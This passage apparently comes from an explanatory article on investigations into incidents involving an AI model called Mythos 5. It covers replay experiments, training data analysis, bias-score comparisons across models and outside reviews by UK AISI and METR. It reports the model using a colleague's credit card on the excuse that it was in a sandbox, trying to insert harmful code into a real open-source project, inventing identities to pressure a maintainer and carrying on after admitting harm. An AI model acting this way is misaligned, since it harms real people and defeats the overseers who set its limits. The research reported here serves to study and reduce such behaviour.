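Language models also classified most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every judgement. They trust differences between conditions more than any single rate, and the figures suggest they are right. At action 67, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations over five turns. In a separate test that sampled one turn from the same point, it went ahead in about 77%. The two tests must have counted different things, so the 45% figure means little by itself, but it is still informative that the rate didn't change with the evidence.

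### Looking for a cause in training

The replays can't explain why Mythos 5 came to reason this way. The researchers therefore investigated whether biased reasoning had been rewarded during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

They found mild forms of it, such as episodes in which the model noticed a rule and then argued that the tests wouldn't check it. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late. If training had steadily rewarded the habit, one would expect the share to grow, so they concluded that their environments don't directly encourage it. But training could still have contributed. Some tasks may have sustained a habit that would otherwise have disappeared, or a habit learned on one kind of task may have emerged in a different form elsewhere.

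One group of training tasks looks more relevant. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or application was simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer tasks where flaws made the intended solution impossible. In one example, the model used a colleague's credit card and reasoned that it was in a sandbox anyway. The websites in these tasks really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The behaviour closely resembles the incident, but it was rare and became rarer during training, and nobody has shown that it caused the later attack.

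The company also compared its models on two sets of simulated scenarios. One measured how biased a model's reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other measured how often the model did something severely harmful in an exercise it couldn't complete without breaking the rules.

| Model | Average bias score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (older) | 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% |
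| Opus 4.8 (older) | 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | about 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | about 1.6 | 33% |

Mythos 5 did by far the most harm, but its reasoning was no more biased than that of the older models, so biased reasoning can't fully explain the difference. Recklessness, or greater persistence with an impossible task, may explain more of it. The comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of scenarios were not the same, and a model plays the other side in them and adapts to each run.

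The best causal evidence comes from changing the training. The researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning, when its average bias score was 5.2, and trained a second version from it on more tasks designed to teach limits. In such a task, the solution might be blocked for a legitimate reason, and the model receives a reward only if it accepts failure. The second version scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

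Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The experiment shows that training on such tasks reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the bias came from, since the score was already 5.2 before the two versions separated. Anthropic found no single root cause.

### A second incident and an outside investigation

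In a separate incident in July, during tests by UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

In October, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of this incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes to itself. When they added a warning before the attack began that its actions could hurt real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.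 This supports the idea of momentum and means the same information can have a large effect at one point and almost none at another.

This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that stating in the notes that the target was a real person did not lower the rate of attack. One possible reason is that Anthropic's edit warned of harm, while the institute's edit stated a fact and left the model to draw the conclusion. The edits may also have come at different points in the run. The institute also found, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, that the model often admitted that going ahead would cause harm and then went ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the July account, in which only a false belief kept the model from behaving well.

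Most of the evidence about the first incident still comes from Anthropic, which trained the model, chose the experiments and wrote the graders. Its revised diagnosis is less flattering than the original, which makes it more credible, but an outsider might have chosen different tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may give it confidential information.

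Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can check how its researchers interpreted the written reasoning. Repeating the replays is harder because it requires access to Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. When the researchers applied the filters from several released models to the transcripts, every filter blocked the exercise at the instruction stage.
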